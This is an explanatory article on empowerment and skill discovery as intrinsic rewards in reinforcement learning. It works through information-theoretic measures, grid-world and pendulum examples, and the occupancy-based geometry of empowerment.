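# Empowerment and skill discovery as intrinsic objectives in reinforcement learning

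## What is an intrinsic objective, and how can control be measured in bits?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. An engineer usually writes the reward for one particular task, such as scoring points in a game or making a walking machine cover distance. An intrinsic objective is a training signal that comes instead from the agent's own interaction with its environment. Some intrinsic objectives reward novelty or surprise, while empowerment and skill discovery reward control. Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's choices can determine what happens next. Skill discovery trains a single policy to produce many behaviours that an observer could tell apart. Researchers hope that agents trained in either way will later learn real tasks quickly, even though those tasks weren't specified during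 training.

### A robot on nine squares

In a simple example, a robot moves on a three-by-three grid of squares with a wall around the outside. At each step it makes one of four moves (up, down, left or right), and a move into the wall leaves it where it was. Reaching the top-right corner earns one point and ends the run.

This is a complete Markov decision process, the standard formal description of a reinforcement learning problem. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) lists its parts: a set of states (here the nine squares), a set of actions (the four moves), a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got to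 its square.

A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The return is the sum of the rewards along a run, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ to the power t, counting from zero. With γ = 0.9, a robot that goes straight from the centre to the corner gets its point on the second move, for a return of 0.9. If it wanders and arrives on the tenth move, the return is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, so the discount alone favours short routes.

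### Why leave the task reward out?

If the floor had a million squares and still only a single point, a robot moving at random would almost never reach it, and until it did, every policy it tried would score zero. Aubret and colleagues give the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* as the typical case. The player scores points only by finding an object or getting out of a room, and simple random exploration hardly ever does either.

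Designers can add rewards for partial progress, but this takes expert knowledge and often goes wrong in ways they did not foresee. For navigation, it is also nearly circular, because giving correct hints about which way to go requires knowing the shortest path, which is already the solution to the problem.

Even after successful training, a robot that has learned to go to the top-right corner has learned little that helps if its next task is in the bottom-left. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of agents that plan with extended behaviours as well as single actions, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) use door-opening as an example of a reusable skill. A robot that has this skill can focus on its task beyond the door instead of the motor control needed to open it. They also caution that a rigid skill may fail on a stuck door that needs a push and a jiggle, and that discovering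 skills takes computation and experience, which is worthwhile only if the skills are used later.

When no task supplies a reward, the agent needs one from another source. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, Belikov (2026) calls a reward intrinsic if it is computed only from what the agent observes during its lifetime, using no hidden properties of the environment. This definition leaves many choices about what to reward.

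### Novelty and control

One option is to reward the robot for reaching unfamiliar states. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) defines a novelty reward as minus the logarithm of the fraction of all visits made to a given state. With logarithms to base 2, a state that accounts for half of the visits gives a reward of 1, and a state that accounts for one visit in a thousand gives about 10. Surprise rewards are similar but use a predictor's probability instead of the visit fraction. On a big empty floor, either reward pushes the robot outwards, as an engineer would want.

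The same reward for rare observations fails if the robot faces a screen that shows one of a thousand pictures at random every second. Each picture stays rare, so the robot keeps earning about 10 per look for as long as it watches. This is called the "noisy TV" problem. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a reason to reward control. The agent earns a reward when variation in its actions leads systematically to variation in the outcome, whether or not anyone values the outcome. For example, a child who discovers that moving a stick moves whatever it touches can later use it to pull in a toy that is out of reach. The paper argues that controllable relations are the ones most likely to serve future goals.

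That is a hypothesis about usefulness, and it needs evidence. Testing it first requires a measure of control that is zero for the screen and positive for the stick.

### Counting in bits

Information theory supplies the measure. It starts from entropy, the uncertainty in a random quantity X:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Ten equally likely outcomes have 3.32 bits. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.469 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right. (Natural logarithms give the same quantity in nats, and one bit is about 0.693 nats.)

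Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty that remains in Y once X is known. If the robot stands on the centre square and chooses among its four moves with equal probability, its next square has an entropy of 2 bits for an observer who doesn't know the move. The move determines the square, so the conditional entropy of the square given the move is zero.

Mutual information is the difference between the two, and it comes out the same from either side:

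$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$$

Both versions give 1.5 bits for the bottom-left corner. Two of the four moves there run into the wall, so a robot that chooses each move with equal probability stays put half the time and reaches each of the two neighbouring squares a quarter of the time. The result therefore has 1.5 bits of entropy, and because the move determines the result, the mutual information is also 1.5 bits. The other version starts from the move, which has 2 bits of entropy. An observer who sees only where the robot ended up can identify the move if the robot changed squares, but has to guess between two moves (1 bit of uncertainty) in the half of cases where it stayed put. That leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average, so the mutual information is again 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits.

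In Belikov's reading of the first version, an agent with this reward has to both make many different futures happen and make each of them predictable from its action.

A little noise can greatly reduce control. Suppose a robot in a corridor chooses left or right with equal probability, and its wheels slip so that it goes the wrong way 10% of the time. The outcome has 1 bit of entropy. Once the choice is known, 0.469 bits of uncertainty remain, so the choice carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of information about the outcome. This is barely half of what a perfectly reliable control would carry, because an observer can't tell which attempts went wrong. At a slip rate of 50%, the choice carries no information. At 100%, it carries the full bit again, because the robot always goes the opposite way and can be steered by anyone who knows this.

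Now suppose the screen has a button, but the pictures keep changing at random whether or not the robot presses it. The picture has log₂ 1000, or 9.97, bits of entropy. Knowing whether the robot pressed the button removes none of it, so the mutual information is 9.97 − 9.97 = 0, as it is for any two independent quantities. If the screen instead stayed blank until the robot pressed the button, the mutual information could reach 1 bit, because the robot could choose between a blank screen and a picture. It still could not choose which picture, so the picture's 9.97 bits of entropy would not add to the mutual information.

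The Kullback-Leibler divergence gives another view of the same quantity. It measures how badly a distribution Q predicts outcomes that really come from P:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

In the corridor, an observer who does not know the robot's choice expects left and right with equal probability. An observer who knows that it chose left expects left with 90% probability and right with 10%. The divergence of the informed forecast from the uninformed one is 0.531 bits, which again equals the mutual information. In general, mutual information is the average divergence of the forecast made after learning the action from the forecast made before. The divergence is not a true distance because the order of P and Q matters, and swapping the two forecasts here gives 0.737 bits.

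All of these figures depend on how the robot chooses. If it goes left 80% of the time, its choice carries only 0.358 bits, and if it always goes left, zero. Channel capacity removes that dependence by taking the best case. It treats the link from input to output as a communication channel and asks for the largest mutual information over all ways of choosing the input:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

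In the slippery corridor, choosing each move equally often is already the best strategy, so the capacity is 0.531 bits. In the corner of the nine squares, a robot that chooses its four moves equally often hits the wall half the time, which gives 1.5 bits. It can get log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, by making its three possible results equally likely instead.

Communication engineers care about capacity because Claude Shannon proved that a sender who encodes messages across many uses of a noisy channel can transmit at any rate below capacity with as small a chance of error as desired. MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* gives the example of a disk drive that flips 10% of its bits, which is mathematically the same as the slippery corridor. Storing every bit three times and taking a majority vote reduces the error to about 3%, at a third of the rate. A robot with only one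 attempt at the corridor cannot use repetition this way, so it still has a 10% chance of going wrong. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to a later state, so a value of 0.531 bits measures the agent's influence on that state but does not guarantee the result of any single action.

The state must also stay fixed during the measurement. Belikov describes an agent that always turns left in one room and right in another. Across the two rooms, its actions and location share a lot of information. Control, however, is measured by I(A;S′|s), the information that the action A carries about the next state S′ when the agent is in a known state s. This is zero for Belikov's agent because it always takes the same action within a given room.

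### Toys that respond

The measure deals with the noisy screen, but that doesn't establish whether it leads an agent to learn anything. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) built a small environment that separates the two questions. A machine has an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent must choose permanently between inspection and play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves a display switched off. Play keeps the display running and reveals nothing. The display shows a digit that the agent controls with buttons and a colour set by a fair coin flip. The agent knows these rules from the start.

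Viteri and colleagues calculated the best policies exactly, so training failures cannot explain the results. Under the surprise reward, every optimal policy skips inspection for any discount factor below 1, because the coin keeps generating reward. A count-based novelty bonus has the same effect over any run of 64 steps or more. Empowerment does not reward the coin's randomness. When button presses are evenly mixed, the display has 2 bits of entropy, but empowerment counts only the 1 bit that comes from the digit. The empowerment-maximising agent still skips inspection, because 1 bit is more than the zero bits available from a dead display.

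This limits a broader claim by Yiu and colleagues that increasing empowerment will lead to a more accurate causal model of the world. Nothing the agent does affects the alarm, so an agent that pursues control has no reason to learn about it, even when it could easily do so. The claim seems safer for the parts of the world the agent can influence. Even there, an agent may settle for controlling too little. Belikov expects an agent to get stuck flipping a switch with many settings, and doubts that any change to the agent will fix this. He proposes changing the environment instead, for instance by making every action use energy and making the motors less reliable as energy runs low, so that the agent has to leave the switch and recharge.

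### Skills

So far the channel's input has been a single action, but it can also be a whole way of behaving. To allow this, we give the policy a second input, z, and write the policy as π(a|s,z). The training procedure draws z at the start of each run and keeps it fixed throughout. This z is a latent variable, which represents nothing in the environment and gets its meaning only from what the policy learns to do with it. A skill is the behaviour that the policy produces for one fixed value of z. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual aim as making different values of z produce distinctly different trajectories, so that an observer can infer z from the trajectory.

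On the nine squares, suppose z takes four equally likely values, and the policy goes to a different corner for each and stays there. The final square identifies z, so z and the final square share 2 bits of information. If two values of z lead to the same corner, z and the final square share 1.5 bits. If the policy ignores z, they share 0 bits. Any four different squares would also give 2 bits, even four close to the starting point.

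Empowerment and skill discovery use the same measure, but empowerment applies it to how much an agent could control from a given state, while skill discovery applies it to how many distinct things the agent can do.

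## How is empowerment defined as the capacity of a channel?

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. They wanted a rule that any agent could use to choose between situations when it has no particular goal. Players of the board game Othello already had such a rule, which was that, other things being equal, they should choose positions that leave them more moves. Similarly, chimpanzees seek status and people seek money, both of which give them more options. Counting the available actions isn't enough, though, because a hundred actions that all have the same result give an agent no control. Klyubin and colleagues therefore used channel capacity to measure how many results an agent can bring about and tell apart.

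### The formula

For an agent that starts in state x and acts for n steps, empowerment is

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(x)=\max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n;\,S_{t+n}\mid x)$$

Here Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions that together form one input to the channel. An agent with five actions and a horizon of three steps has 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible inputs. The output, S at time t+n, is what the agent's sensors report after the last action, and earlier readings do not count. *Empowerment*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv from the same year, describes an agent with "free will", whose choice of sequence depends on nothing else in the world. Otherwise the number could reflect a mere correlation, like the one between room and turn in Belikov's two-room example.

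The formula takes a maximum over p(aⁿ), the probabilities of the different sequences, because the agent has no default behaviour that could supply them. Choosing sequences evenly gave slightly less than the capacity in the corner of the nine squares, and Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, show that the shortfall can be much larger. Suppose that 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent chooses evenly among the actions, it nearly always reaches the first state, and its choice carries only about 0.08 bits. The capacity is 1 bit, because the agent can reach either state at will and the best distribution uses the hundredth action half the time.

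Longer sequences make the problem worse. In another of their examples, an agent with two actions can fall into a trap state that it can never leave. From one particular state, the agent has two fully distinguishable choices at every horizon, so the capacity always corresponds to 2 outcomes. But by five steps, so many of the 32 possible action sequences end in the trap that choosing uniformly among them conveys only as much information as a choice among 1.14 equally likely outcomes.

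The maximising distribution is used only to score the state. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a review of the idea's first eight years, stress that it differs from how an empowerment-seeking agent behaves. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) calls it the "probing policy". An empowerment-seeking agent typically looks one move ahead. It predicts which state each action would lead to, calculates the empowerment of each of those states, and takes the action with the highest score. Once it reaches a state with many options, it may stay there and use none of them. For this reason, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, call the 2005 measure potential empowerment.

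### Counting cells

In a world without randomness, the formula reduces to counting. The actions determine the final state, so the mutual information is simply the entropy of that state, as it was on the nine squares. That entropy is highest when all the reachable states are equally likely. The agent can always make them so, by picking one sequence for each state and choosing evenly among those. With N reachable states,

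$$\mathfrak{E}_n = \max H(S_{t+n}) = \log_2 N$$

If the grid robot also has a fifth action, "stay", it has 25 two-step sequences on an open floor far from any wall. Five of them end where they began, because the robot stays twice or undoes its first move. The others take it to the four adjacent cells, the four diagonal cells and the four cells two squares away in a straight line. Including the starting cell, the robot can reach 13 cells, so its two-step empowerment is log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits. In n steps on an unbounded grid, it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells.

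From a corner, the robot can reach only 6 cells in two steps: the corner itself, its two neighbours, one diagonal cell and the two cells further along the walls. Empowerment there is 2.58 bits, so a robot that maximizes empowerment moves away from corners.

Without "stay", the robot could not finish on a cell adjacent to its start after two moves, so it could reach only 9 cells instead of 13. If its moves sometimes failed, counting reachable cells would overstate its control. The slippery corridor, for example, has two reachable ends but a capacity of only 0.531 bits. Computing capacity in noisy cases like this requires a numerical algorithm.

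### What the number leaves out

Empowerment includes only the effects the agent can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that you can make a particular neuron fire. If you never perceive the result, even indirectly, the neuron adds nothing to your empowerment.

They tested the same point by putting a box on an unbounded grid and calculating five-step empowerment around it. With no box, the agent can reach 61 cells from anywhere, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits. A box that it cannot move blocks some paths and lowers empowerment nearby to as little as 5.86 bits, whether or not the agent can see the box. A box that it can both push and see raises empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, because two routes to the same cell may leave the box in different places. If the agent can push the box but not see it, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, because the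 agent still moves the box but its sensors don't register where the box ends up.

The empowerment an agent can calculate for itself also depends on what it knows about its starting point. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) describes an endless grid on which four moves lead to four different coordinates, which gives an agent that knows its position 2 bits of empowerment. An agent that has no idea where it is cannot predict the coordinates that any move will produce, so it calculates its empowerment as zero.

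Random variety adds nothing to empowerment, as the screen of random pictures showed, and noise in the results of actions reduces it. Salge and colleagues point out that a poorly explored place looks noisy to a learning agent that can't yet predict it, so the agent may avoid the place even when a little exploration would show that it offers plenty of control.

Empowerment also doesn't measure how good or bad outcomes are. If one of the 13 cells contained a pit from which the robot could not climb out, falling in would still count as one of 13 distinguishable results. The danger affects only the score of the pit itself, which is zero because every action there has the same result. Klyubin and colleagues suggest handling predators the same way, because a dead agent's actions make no difference. An empowerment-seeking agent then avoids death because it removes control, and it would avoid a harmless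 place with equally few options just as strongly.

### How far ahead to look

The horizon n is a free parameter, and changing it can change which states have the highest empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment for every cell of a 10 × 10 maze at four horizons. At one step, only the walls next to the agent matter, and empowerment ranges from 1 bit (two reachable cells) to 2.32 bits (five). An agent in a small room with no wall directly beside it therefore scores the same as one in an open field. At five steps, empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits (11 to 46 reachable cells) and reflects how well each cell connects to the rest of the maze.

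A longer horizon isn't always better. Given 100 steps, the agent could reach all 100 cells from any starting cell, so every cell would score log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, and the agent would have no reason to prefer one over another. A sensor that recorded every past action would have a similar effect, because every sequence would count as a separate outcome wherever the agent stood. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which agents that know everything and can do everything find no structure in the world to guide them. Useful differences between states appear only when the agent's reach or its senses are limited, and the review leaves open what the right limits are.

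A short horizon has the opposite weakness. Jung and colleagues calculated three-step empowerment in the taxi problem, a standard test in which a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid collects a passenger at one marked location and delivers them to another. Their taxi had a 20% chance of moving at random. The scores rose around the waiting passenger and, once the passenger was aboard, around the destination, because the taxi could also pick up or drop off the passenger there. But the rise extended only two squares, so the scores would not alert a taxi further away to the passenger's presence.

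### Fixed plans and reactive behaviour

The 2005 definition is open-loop, meaning the agent commits to all n actions in advance and looks only at the final result. Real agents usually watch what happens and adjust, which a closed-loop definition allows.

If the environment has no randomness and the agent knows its starting point, it can reach the same final states whether it fixes its actions in advance or chooses them as it observes, because it could have predicted every observation. Randomness can change this. Suppose a coin flip sends a robot into one of two rooms, each with two buttons that control the same lamp. In the first room the left button turns the lamp on and the right button turns it off; in the second room the buttons are reversed. The final sensor reading shows only the lamp. A robot that must choose its button before the flip has zero empowerment, because either button gives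 a lit lamp half the time. A robot that can look at the room first can always get the result it wants, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

Most early work used the open-loop version anyway, because each fixed sequence can be treated as a single action and the standard theory of channels then applies directly. Salge and colleagues report that Philippe Capdepuy showed an example in 2010 in which feedback increased empowerment. They nevertheless hypothesized that feedback would make little difference in most scenarios, though it would require much more computation. The lamp is the kind of case where this hypothesis would fail.

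A recent closed-loop version appears in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), which measures the empowerment of a person who can see the state while acting. It uses directed information, a form of mutual information that respects the order of events:

$$\max \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(A_{1:t};\,S_t \mid \xi_{0:t-1}) \;\le\; T\log_2|\mathcal{A}|$$

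Each term is the information that the actions so far carry about the newest state S_t, given the path ξ up to that point. The sum runs over T steps and is at most T times the logarithm of the number of actions.

This version also scores the whole path, whereas the 2005 version scores only the endpoint. On the open grid, two steps with five actions produce 25 different paths to the 13 cells, so empowerment rises from 3.70 to 4.64 bits, the upper limit. The robot therefore scores higher for having two routes to the same place, which is appropriate only if the route matters.

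### Early demonstrations

Klyubin and colleagues compared their maze scores with the average shortest distance from each cell to all the others. Cells with higher ten-step empowerment tended to have shorter average distances, even though empowerment uses only what lies within ten steps and the average distance depends on the entire maze. Salge and colleagues review later work that found similar correlations in other worlds, but the correlation did not hold when an agent was too far from a pushable box to reach it within its horizon.

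Empowerment can also guide the design of an agent's body. In their companion paper, Klyubin and colleagues placed an agent on an endless grid with a signal source at the centre. Its sensor sampled up to 20 nearby cells and reported which had the strongest signal. An evolutionary algorithm, which kept the five best designs in each generation and mutated them, searched for the layout with the highest four-step empowerment, minus a tiny penalty for each sampled cell. This score did not explicitly reward sensing position or direction. Still, for an agent starting at the source, the best sensor was a cluster of points that located the agent relative to the source, and it achieved 4.32 bits, the maximum for 20 possible readings. Far from the source, the best sensors gave only its direction, and empowerment fell to 2.81 bits at the most distant starting point.

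Jung and colleagues moved from grids to simulated physics. Their first task was a pole attached to a motor too weak to lift it directly, so the pole had to swing back and forth to build up energy. The agent chose among five levels of torque, held each for 0.2 seconds, and always moved towards the state with the highest three-step empowerment. Starting with the pole hanging down, it swung the pole up and kept it balanced for the rest of a 20-second run. An optimal controller given the upright position as its goal behaved almost identically.

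This is partly because gravity magnifies small differences in torque near the top, whereas a hanging pole tends to swing back, so the same 125 sequences end further apart when the pole is upright. The distance matters only because Jung and colleagues added noise to the simulation. Without noise, all 125 sequences would normally give slightly different results, so every state would get the same maximum score of about 7 bits. Although the agent had no explicit goal, the researchers chose the amount of noise for each task by trial and error and picked the shortest horizon that produced the effect they wanted.

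Two harder tasks gave similar results. With three-step empowerment, a simulated bicycle stayed upright for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting leans, and many of the failures began in positions from which no controller could have recovered. The acrobot is a two-part model of a gymnast hanging from a bar, and it can apply force only at the hips. With five-step empowerment, it swung itself up into a handstand and held it. One of its three actions was a ready-made balancing controller that works only close to the handstand, so empowerment produced the swing-up and the choice to use that controller, but not the balancing itself.

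In a further pendulum experiment, the agent had to learn the physics as it went along. It settled into its final behaviour after 3 episodes, while R-MAX, a standard algorithm that had an explicit goal and explored exhaustively, took 23 to 165. R-MAX eventually did somewhat better on the measure it was optimising. The difference in speed is hard to attribute to empowerment alone, because the empowerment agent also had a model that generalised smoothly between states, while R-MAX had to learn each cell of a grid separately.

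In all of these tasks, the agent moves through a world whose layout it does not change. Salge and colleagues (2014) let an agent rearrange a three-dimensional world of blocks inspired by the game *Minecraft*. The agent had an exact model of the world and estimated its empowerment by sampling random action sequences and counting the different locations where they ended. Because only the agent's final location counted, changing the blocks raised its empowerment only if it altered where the agent could go. Agents with different bodies left recognisably different structures. When the world contained hazards, the agent first secured its survival and then made more of the world accessible.

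### The hypothesis

In their 2013 review, Salge and colleagues made the hope behind these experiments explicit as the AI Empowerment Hypothesis, which states that empowerment gives an agent a motivation that does not depend on any task and produces behaviour that helps with a range of goals. One argument for it is that an agent in a well-connected place is, on average, close to whatever goal it is given. Jung and colleagues compare this to a goalkeeper who stands in the middle of the goal before a penalty because the ball could go either way.

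The successes with the pole, the bicycle and the gymnast are weaker evidence than they seem, because the aim in each task was to avoid states where control is lost, which is close to what empowerment measures. Jung and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the same agent would fail if the task were to hold the pole at a slant. They consider such a target unnatural when nothing else is specified, but real tasks often have arbitrary targets.

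Salge and colleagues accept this objection in its general form, that an agent maximising empowerment will not seek out a goal state where empowerment is low. They also say that the evidence so far is not conclusive and that the hypothesis may be too general to test without applying it to a specific scenario. "A range of goals" could mean most of the tasks people care about or only those that resemble balancing a pole. Ji and colleagues address the question with theorems about adapting to unknown rewards, and describe their result as a partial answer.

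## What changes when empowerment is defined over state occupancy?

Empowerment over n steps depends only on what the agent senses after its last action. The return in reinforcement learning covers the whole future, with later rewards counting for less. Ji and colleagues use a version of empowerment that treats the future the same way, replacing the fixed horizon with a discount factor. This lets them prove geometric facts about what a high score means.

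### Stopping at a random time

Suppose that a robot follows a policy π from state s₀ and that, before each move, the run ends with probability 1 − γ. The discounted state occupancy is the distribution of the state in which the run ends:

$$p^{\pi}(s_+\mid s_0)=\sum_{t\ge 0}\Pr(s_t=s_+\mid s_0,\pi)\,(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{t}$$

The factor (1 − γ)γᵗ is the probability of stopping after exactly t moves under a geometric distribution. The random stop is just a way to interpret the weights, and the robot doesn't have to actually stop.

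On the nine squares, let γ be 0.9 and let the robot go up from the centre, then right, and stay in the corner. It has a 10% chance of stopping in the centre, 9% on the top middle square and 81% in the corner. The average run lasts γ/(1 − γ) = 9 moves.

If the reward depends only on the state, occupancy is enough to calculate the return. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) uses the fact that the expected reward at the stopping state equals 1 − γ times the expected return. If the robot received one point for every step it spent in the corner, its return would be 8.1. Multiplying that by 1 − γ, which is 0.1 here, gives 0.81, the robot's occupancy of the corner.

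Occupancy also has a recursive form. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to learn occupancy from recorded single moves. At each state, the run either stops, with probability 1 − γ, or moves to the next state, where the same rule applies. With γ = 0.9, the robot's occupancy of the corner is 0.9 from the top middle square, so from the centre, one move earlier, it is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

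### Two changes to the definition

Ji and colleagues change both ends of the channel. Its input is now a skill z instead of a list of n actions, which makes the measure closed-loop. Its output is the state at the random stopping time instead of the state after n steps:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{pot}}(s_0)=\max_{\pi}\, I^{\pi}(Z;S_+\mid s_0)$$

A corridor of three squares illustrates the second change. The robot can move left, move right or stay, and nothing is random. In two steps it can reach all three squares from anywhere, so the older measure gives every square log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. With the occupancy measure and γ = 0.9, the middle square scores 1.26 bits and each end scores 1.13. A robot crossing the whole corridor sometimes stops on the way, so distance matters even when every square is within reach. The difference disappears only as γ approaches 1.

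Counting reachable states no longer gives the exact empowerment. Suppose an agent must move immediately from its starting state to one of four rooms and stay there. The older measure gives 2 bits. With γ = 0.9, one run in ten stops before the first move and provides no information about the choice of room, so the agent's empowerment is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 bits. For K rooms, Ji and colleagues get γ log K.

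Garg and colleagues point out that in a continuous world without randomness, the formula gives K skills a score of γ log K whenever their paths never share a state after the start, however close those paths are. The score therefore grows without limit as skills are added. They add a fixed amount of noise to the agent's actions so that nearby paths overlap and the score reflects how far apart the futures are. Jung and colleagues needed noise for the same reason when they swung up the pole.

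### Having control and using it

Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, called empowerment a "potential quantity" to distinguish it from the information that the agent's controller really sends. Ji and colleagues call their version of the second quantity effective empowerment. It is the mutual information for one particular set of skills, with no maximisation:

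$$\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{eff}}(\pi,s_0)=I^{\pi}(Z;S_+\mid s_0)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\!\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^{\pi}(s_+\mid s_0,z)\,\|\,p^{\pi}(s_+\mid s_0)\big)\right]$$

The last distribution is the average occupancy over all the skills. If every skill keeps the robot in the middle of the corridor, each skill's occupancy equals the average, so effective empowerment is zero. Potential empowerment is still 1.26 bits, because a better set of skills exists. The effective empowerment of any set of skills is a lower bound on the potential empowerment from the same starting state.

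Ji and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot on a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. One policy receives potential empowerment as its reward at every step, so the robot climbs to the top, where many routes are open, and stays there. A second policy takes a skill z as input and maximises effective empowerment from the top. Each value of z sends the robot down a different route, so an observer at the bottom can tell which skill it followed, but the robot then has fewer routes open to it than it had at the top.

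The climbing policy maximises the discounted sum of potential empowerment over all the states it visits, whereas earlier empowerment-seeking agents typically compared only the states one move away. It will therefore pass through states with low potential empowerment to reach states where it is high.

Skill-learning methods usually optimise effective empowerment from a fixed starting state, so they are closer to using the options available from that state than to seeking states with more options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) applies a measure of effective empowerment to a person's actions.

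Effective empowerment is defined with skills drawn with equal probability, whereas channel capacity allows any distribution over skills. With finitely many skills, effective empowerment can therefore be lower than channel capacity. In an example by Ji and colleagues, one skill always leads to outcome B, while the other leads to A half the time and to B otherwise. Using them equally often gives 0.311 bits, but using the unreliable skill only 40% of the time gives 0.322. If z is instead a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the policy can use the unreliable skill when z is below 0.4 and the other skill otherwise, which gives the full 0.322 bits.

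### The set of reachable futures

Drawing every future the agent can bring about helps show what potential empowerment measures. An occupancy assigns a probability to each state, so for the corridor it is a list of three numbers that add up to 1, which can be plotted as a point in a triangle. At each corner, the agent is certain to stop on one particular square, and at the centre, it is equally likely to stop on any of the three.

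Because of the dynamics and discounting, the robot can't achieve every occupancy in this triangle. Suppose γ = 0.5 and the robot starts in the middle square. If it stays there, its occupancy is the "middle" corner of the triangle. If it goes left and stays there, half of its runs end before the first move, so its occupancy is halfway along the edge between "middle" and "left". If it goes right instead, its occupancy is halfway between "middle" and "right". These three points are the corners of a smaller triangle that contains every occupancy the robot can achieve from the middle square.

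Occupancies inside the smaller triangle are reachable because policies can be mixed. If the robot flips a coin at the start to decide whether to stay or go left, its occupancy is the average of those two policies' occupancies. Eysenbach and colleagues use a standard result that some policy without memory always achieves the same average. With more states, the reachable set is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners that can have many dimensions. Each corner, or vertex, is the occupancy of a policy that makes no random choices. Some policies without random choices have occupancies that aren't at a vertex. For example, if the robot shuttles between the middle and left squares, its occupancy lies partway along an edge.

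Eysenbach and colleagues show that every reward that depends only on the state has an optimal policy at some vertex, and that every vertex is optimal for some such reward.

The polytope depends on where the robot starts. If the robot starts at the left end of the corridor, the polytope is still a triangle but has half the area, because the robot needs two moves to reach the far end and more of its occupancy is where it started.

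### Empowerment as a radius

The central theorem of Ji and colleagues gives the size of this polytope in bits:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{pot}}(s_0)=\min_{q}\;\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s_0)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

Here 𝒫(s₀) is the set of occupancies reachable from s₀, and q is any distribution over states. For each candidate centre q, the right-hand side takes the distance to the furthest reachable occupancy, then minimises that distance over q. This is like placing a fire station so that the most remote house is as close as possible. Distance here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the occupancy from the centre, and the minimised value is the radius.

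It may seem odd that pushing skills apart should also find the best centre, but the proof is short.

1. For a given set of skills, mutual information is the average divergence of the skills' occupancies from their own average. Measuring from any other q only increases the average divergence. So mutual information can't exceed the average divergence from q, which in turn can't exceed the largest divergence of any reachable occupancy from q. Since this is true for every q, empowerment is at most the radius.

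2. Now take the best possible set of skills, and suppose that some reachable occupancy lies further from their average than the current mutual information. Giving that occupancy a little probability, as an extra skill, would then increase the mutual information. This is impossible, because the set was already the best. Every reachable occupancy is therefore within that distance of the average, so the radius is at most the empowerment. The two are equal, and the centre is the average occupancy of the best skills.

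3. The skills' average distance from the centre equals the empowerment, and none of them is further away than that. An average can equal the maximum only if every term does, so every skill that the agent uses is at exactly the maximum distance.

4. A mixture of two different occupancies is always closer to the centre than the further of the two. An optimal skill therefore can't be a mixture, and must be at a vertex.

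In the corridor with γ = 0.5, the best skills from the middle square are to stay, go left and go right, each with probability one-third. Their average occupancy is 1/6 left, 2/3 middle and 1/6 right. Each skill's divergence from this average is log₂ 1.5, or 0.585 bits, which is the potential empowerment. A policy that flips a coin between staying and going left has a divergence of only 0.27 bits, so the best set of skills doesn't include it. From the left end, the potential empowerment is 0.392 bits.

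Skills at equal distance need not be used equally often. From the left end, the robot should stay 52% of the time, go to the middle 29% of the time and go to the far right 19% of the time. Not every vertex has to become a skill, because some may lie inside the radius. Eysenbach and colleagues give a three-state example in which the best solution uses only two skills.

Together, the best skills must cover every reachable state. If the centre gave a reachable state zero probability, a skill that visited that state would be infinitely far from the centre. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) proves a similar result for the state after n steps. However, the skills may spend little time in some states. From the left end of the corridor, the best skills together put just under 5% of their occupancy on the far square.

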